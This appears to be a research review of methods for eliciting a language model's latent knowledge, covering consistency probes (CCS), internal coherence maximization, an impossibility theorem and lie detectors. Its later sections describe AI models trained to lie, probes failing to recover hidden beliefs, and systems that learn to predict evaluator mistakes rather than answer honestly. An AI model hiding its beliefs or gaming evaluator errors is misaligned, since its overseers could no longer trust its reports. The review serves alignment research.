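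Five of the critics published their credences in 2023. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly helpful in carrying out strategies for AI alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These are predictions about usefulness, so a method could classify benchmark questions well without contradicting them. The critics said that any of three results would make them substantially more hopeful:

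- a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss with a strong argument for why it would identify the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered

### What logic can exclude

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no set of consistency rules can isolate truth. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

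Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

so the probabilities that a statement is "true and commonly believed" obey the same rule as the probabilities that it is true.

The identity alone doesn't show that CCS would accept this feature, because CCS applies one probe to both a statement and its negation. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the two outputs would add up to 0 instead of 1. The other example, "most people believe this", avoids this problem if everyone has an opinion and there is no tie, because most people then believe either the statement or its negation, but not both.

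Stricter rules could exclude majority belief. Suppose three people have opinions about two unrelated claims, A and B:

| Person | A | B | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | True | True | True |
| Second | True | False | False |
| Third | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

The majority accepts A and B separately but rejects "A and B", which is inconsistent. Each person in the table is consistent, however, so no logical rule can exclude any of them. For n logically independent claims, there are 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers, and only one is entirely true. Logical checks can therefore rule out a feature that gives inconsistent answers, but they can't distinguish the truth from a consistent set of mistakes.

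Besides logical requirements, Levinstein and Herrmann discuss the requirement that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it. A researcher could test this without labels by changing the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. But a model would also use its representation of a simulated character's beliefs to predict what that character says next.

### Testing negated statements

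Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on Meta's language model LLaMA 30b, using short factual statements paired with their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
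| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

In the top two rows, the probes called nearly every plain statement true and nearly every negated one false. Normalization prevents a linear probe from doing this, but the probes in the table were small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries. Suppose the plain statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, but the product of the coordinates still separates them perfectly. These two results are therefore weaker evidence against linear CCS probes. In the bottom row, the probe found another feature unrelated to truth.

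Labels didn't solve the problem either. Probes trained on labeled plain statements about other subjects were 81–83% accurate on new scientific facts, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the plain one right, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. When the researchers added the plain versions of the test statements and 550 labeled negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

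These failures don't show that models lack a representation of truth that handles negation, since Schouten and Bloem found one for statements about cities.

### Labels that predict one another

The strongest evidence on the hopeful side is a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced in June 2025. Burns is one of the paper's authors. ICM searches for a set of labels that a language model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent. It scores a set of labels y for examples x by

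U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I

where I counts contradictions. To get each probability, the researchers put the other labeled examples in the model's prompt and ask for the remaining label. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −11. At 0.6 it is about −51. A high sum means that the labels seem to follow a single concept the model recognizes.

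Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search proceeds.

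The last step lets the search escape from a poor set of labels early on. The search can also return to an example and change its label.

Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, which is another form of collapse. Simple rules prevent this, such as the rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without such rules, the search almost always collapsed on a task comparing chatbot answers, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

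The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. They also trained CCS probes on three of the tasks and reported results from the best layer.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
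| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

The blog task is especially relevant because the five people the researchers hired were only 60% accurate, and ICM did more than reproduce their judgments. However, a model is unlikely to represent people's wrong guesses about bloggers, so there may have been little risk of ICM finding human opinion instead of the truth.

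The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary of the project by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

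ICM did no better than chance at choosing the poem that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the poems or the question indicated a preference for the sun, so any method without labels would have failed. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when truth is present but another feature is more salient.

### Why the method did so well

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM mattered. Just showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the task clear. Bootstrapped prompting that also enforced consistency closed 83–100% of the gap.

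They also found that ICM's strong result on misconceptions depended partly on the correct labels. The consistency rule for that data set allowed two answers to the same question to share a label only if their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forces the search to label all of these true or all of them false, so if it labels one correctly, it labels the others correctly too. The rules for the mathematics and chatbot tasks don't reveal the answers in this way.

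When the same researchers ran the published ICM code on the chatbot task, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the model was trained on correct labels, while the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training sets teach a model something new, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned. They see no strong reason to expect these simple methods to bring out knowledge beyond human ability, because a consistent and salient human belief may be wrong.

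### From outputs to activations

ICM uses the probabilities a model gives to the words "True" and "False" rather than its activations. This gives it an advantage over CCS because the model has already learned what those words mean and the prompt describes the task, which both help to identify the concept and name the two groups. In one test, ICM lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when all its starting labels were wrong.

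The wording of the task isn't always enough to single out truth. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, followed political leaning instead of factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM itself on those statements, so it might have done better or worse.

The idea of mutually predictable labels carries over to activations, where a probe can be built to find labels such that a linear classifier could predict each point's label from the other labeled points. In a preliminary comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues, such a probe did about as well as CCS and often nearly as well as a probe trained with correct labels. They describe the method as another way to maximize the margin between two groups, much as the confidence loss does.

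Such a probe should therefore favor the same wrong features. In the two-feature example, the irrelevant feature and the target both give perfectly predictable labels, but the irrelevant feature's groups lie three times as far from the boundary as the target's.

### An impossibility theorem for training by feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a different approach, which uses feedback to train a system to answer questions honestly. They call an answer honest if the system assigns it the highest probability. An evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

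Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether computer code is correct. The system could learn to report what it thinks of the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will think. Friedl and colleagues call a system of the latter kind an evaluation simulator. They prove a result for each of two situations:

- If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the maximum expected reward is an evaluation simulator.
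- If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or an evaluation simulator.

The result for a perfect engineer follows because honest answers and predictions of the engineer's verdict are identical throughout training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only on code that fools the engineer. The feedback therefore can't distinguish between them, just as unlabeled reviews can't show which of several splits the researcher wants.

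This result assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between all systems that do equally well in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. If training tends to find simple solutions, and honesty is simpler than predicting the evaluator, developers who knew this could expect an honest system. One commenter on Burns's argument called this the central empirical question and gave honesty better than even odds of being the simpler solution, at least for some time after models pass human ability.

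The proofs also make the generous assumptions that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. The result for fallible engineers further requires that the system's answers affect only its reward. Friedl and colleagues expect that relaxing the assumption about shared variables would create more difficulties.

The theorem doesn't cover unsupervised probes. It treats a system as a rule that maps situations to behavior, and it concerns feedback on that behavior. A CCS probe reads activations, gets no feedback on its answers and leaves the model unchanged. Friedl and colleagues leave methods that look inside a model to future work. CCS also favors prominent features over others, so whether it finds truth depends on whether truth is prominent enough.

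The theorem can still apply to unsupervised labels if developers use them as feedback. In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, the evaluator was a reward model trained on such labels. If the reward model's mistakes are predictable, an assistant that learned to earn the highest possible reward would repeat them.

### Models trained to lie

Testing whether a probe finds a model's own belief requires a model that believes one thing and says another. *Did you lie* reports that most existing models trained for this purpose don't clearly do this. Its researchers trained 13 new ones and looked in the models' written reasoning for evidence of a belief contrary to what they said.

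Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. When models had instead been trained to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Training may have changed how the models represented the truth, or made some other feature more prominent. In either case, success on prompted lies is weak evidence that a detector would recognize a belief that a model has learned to hide.
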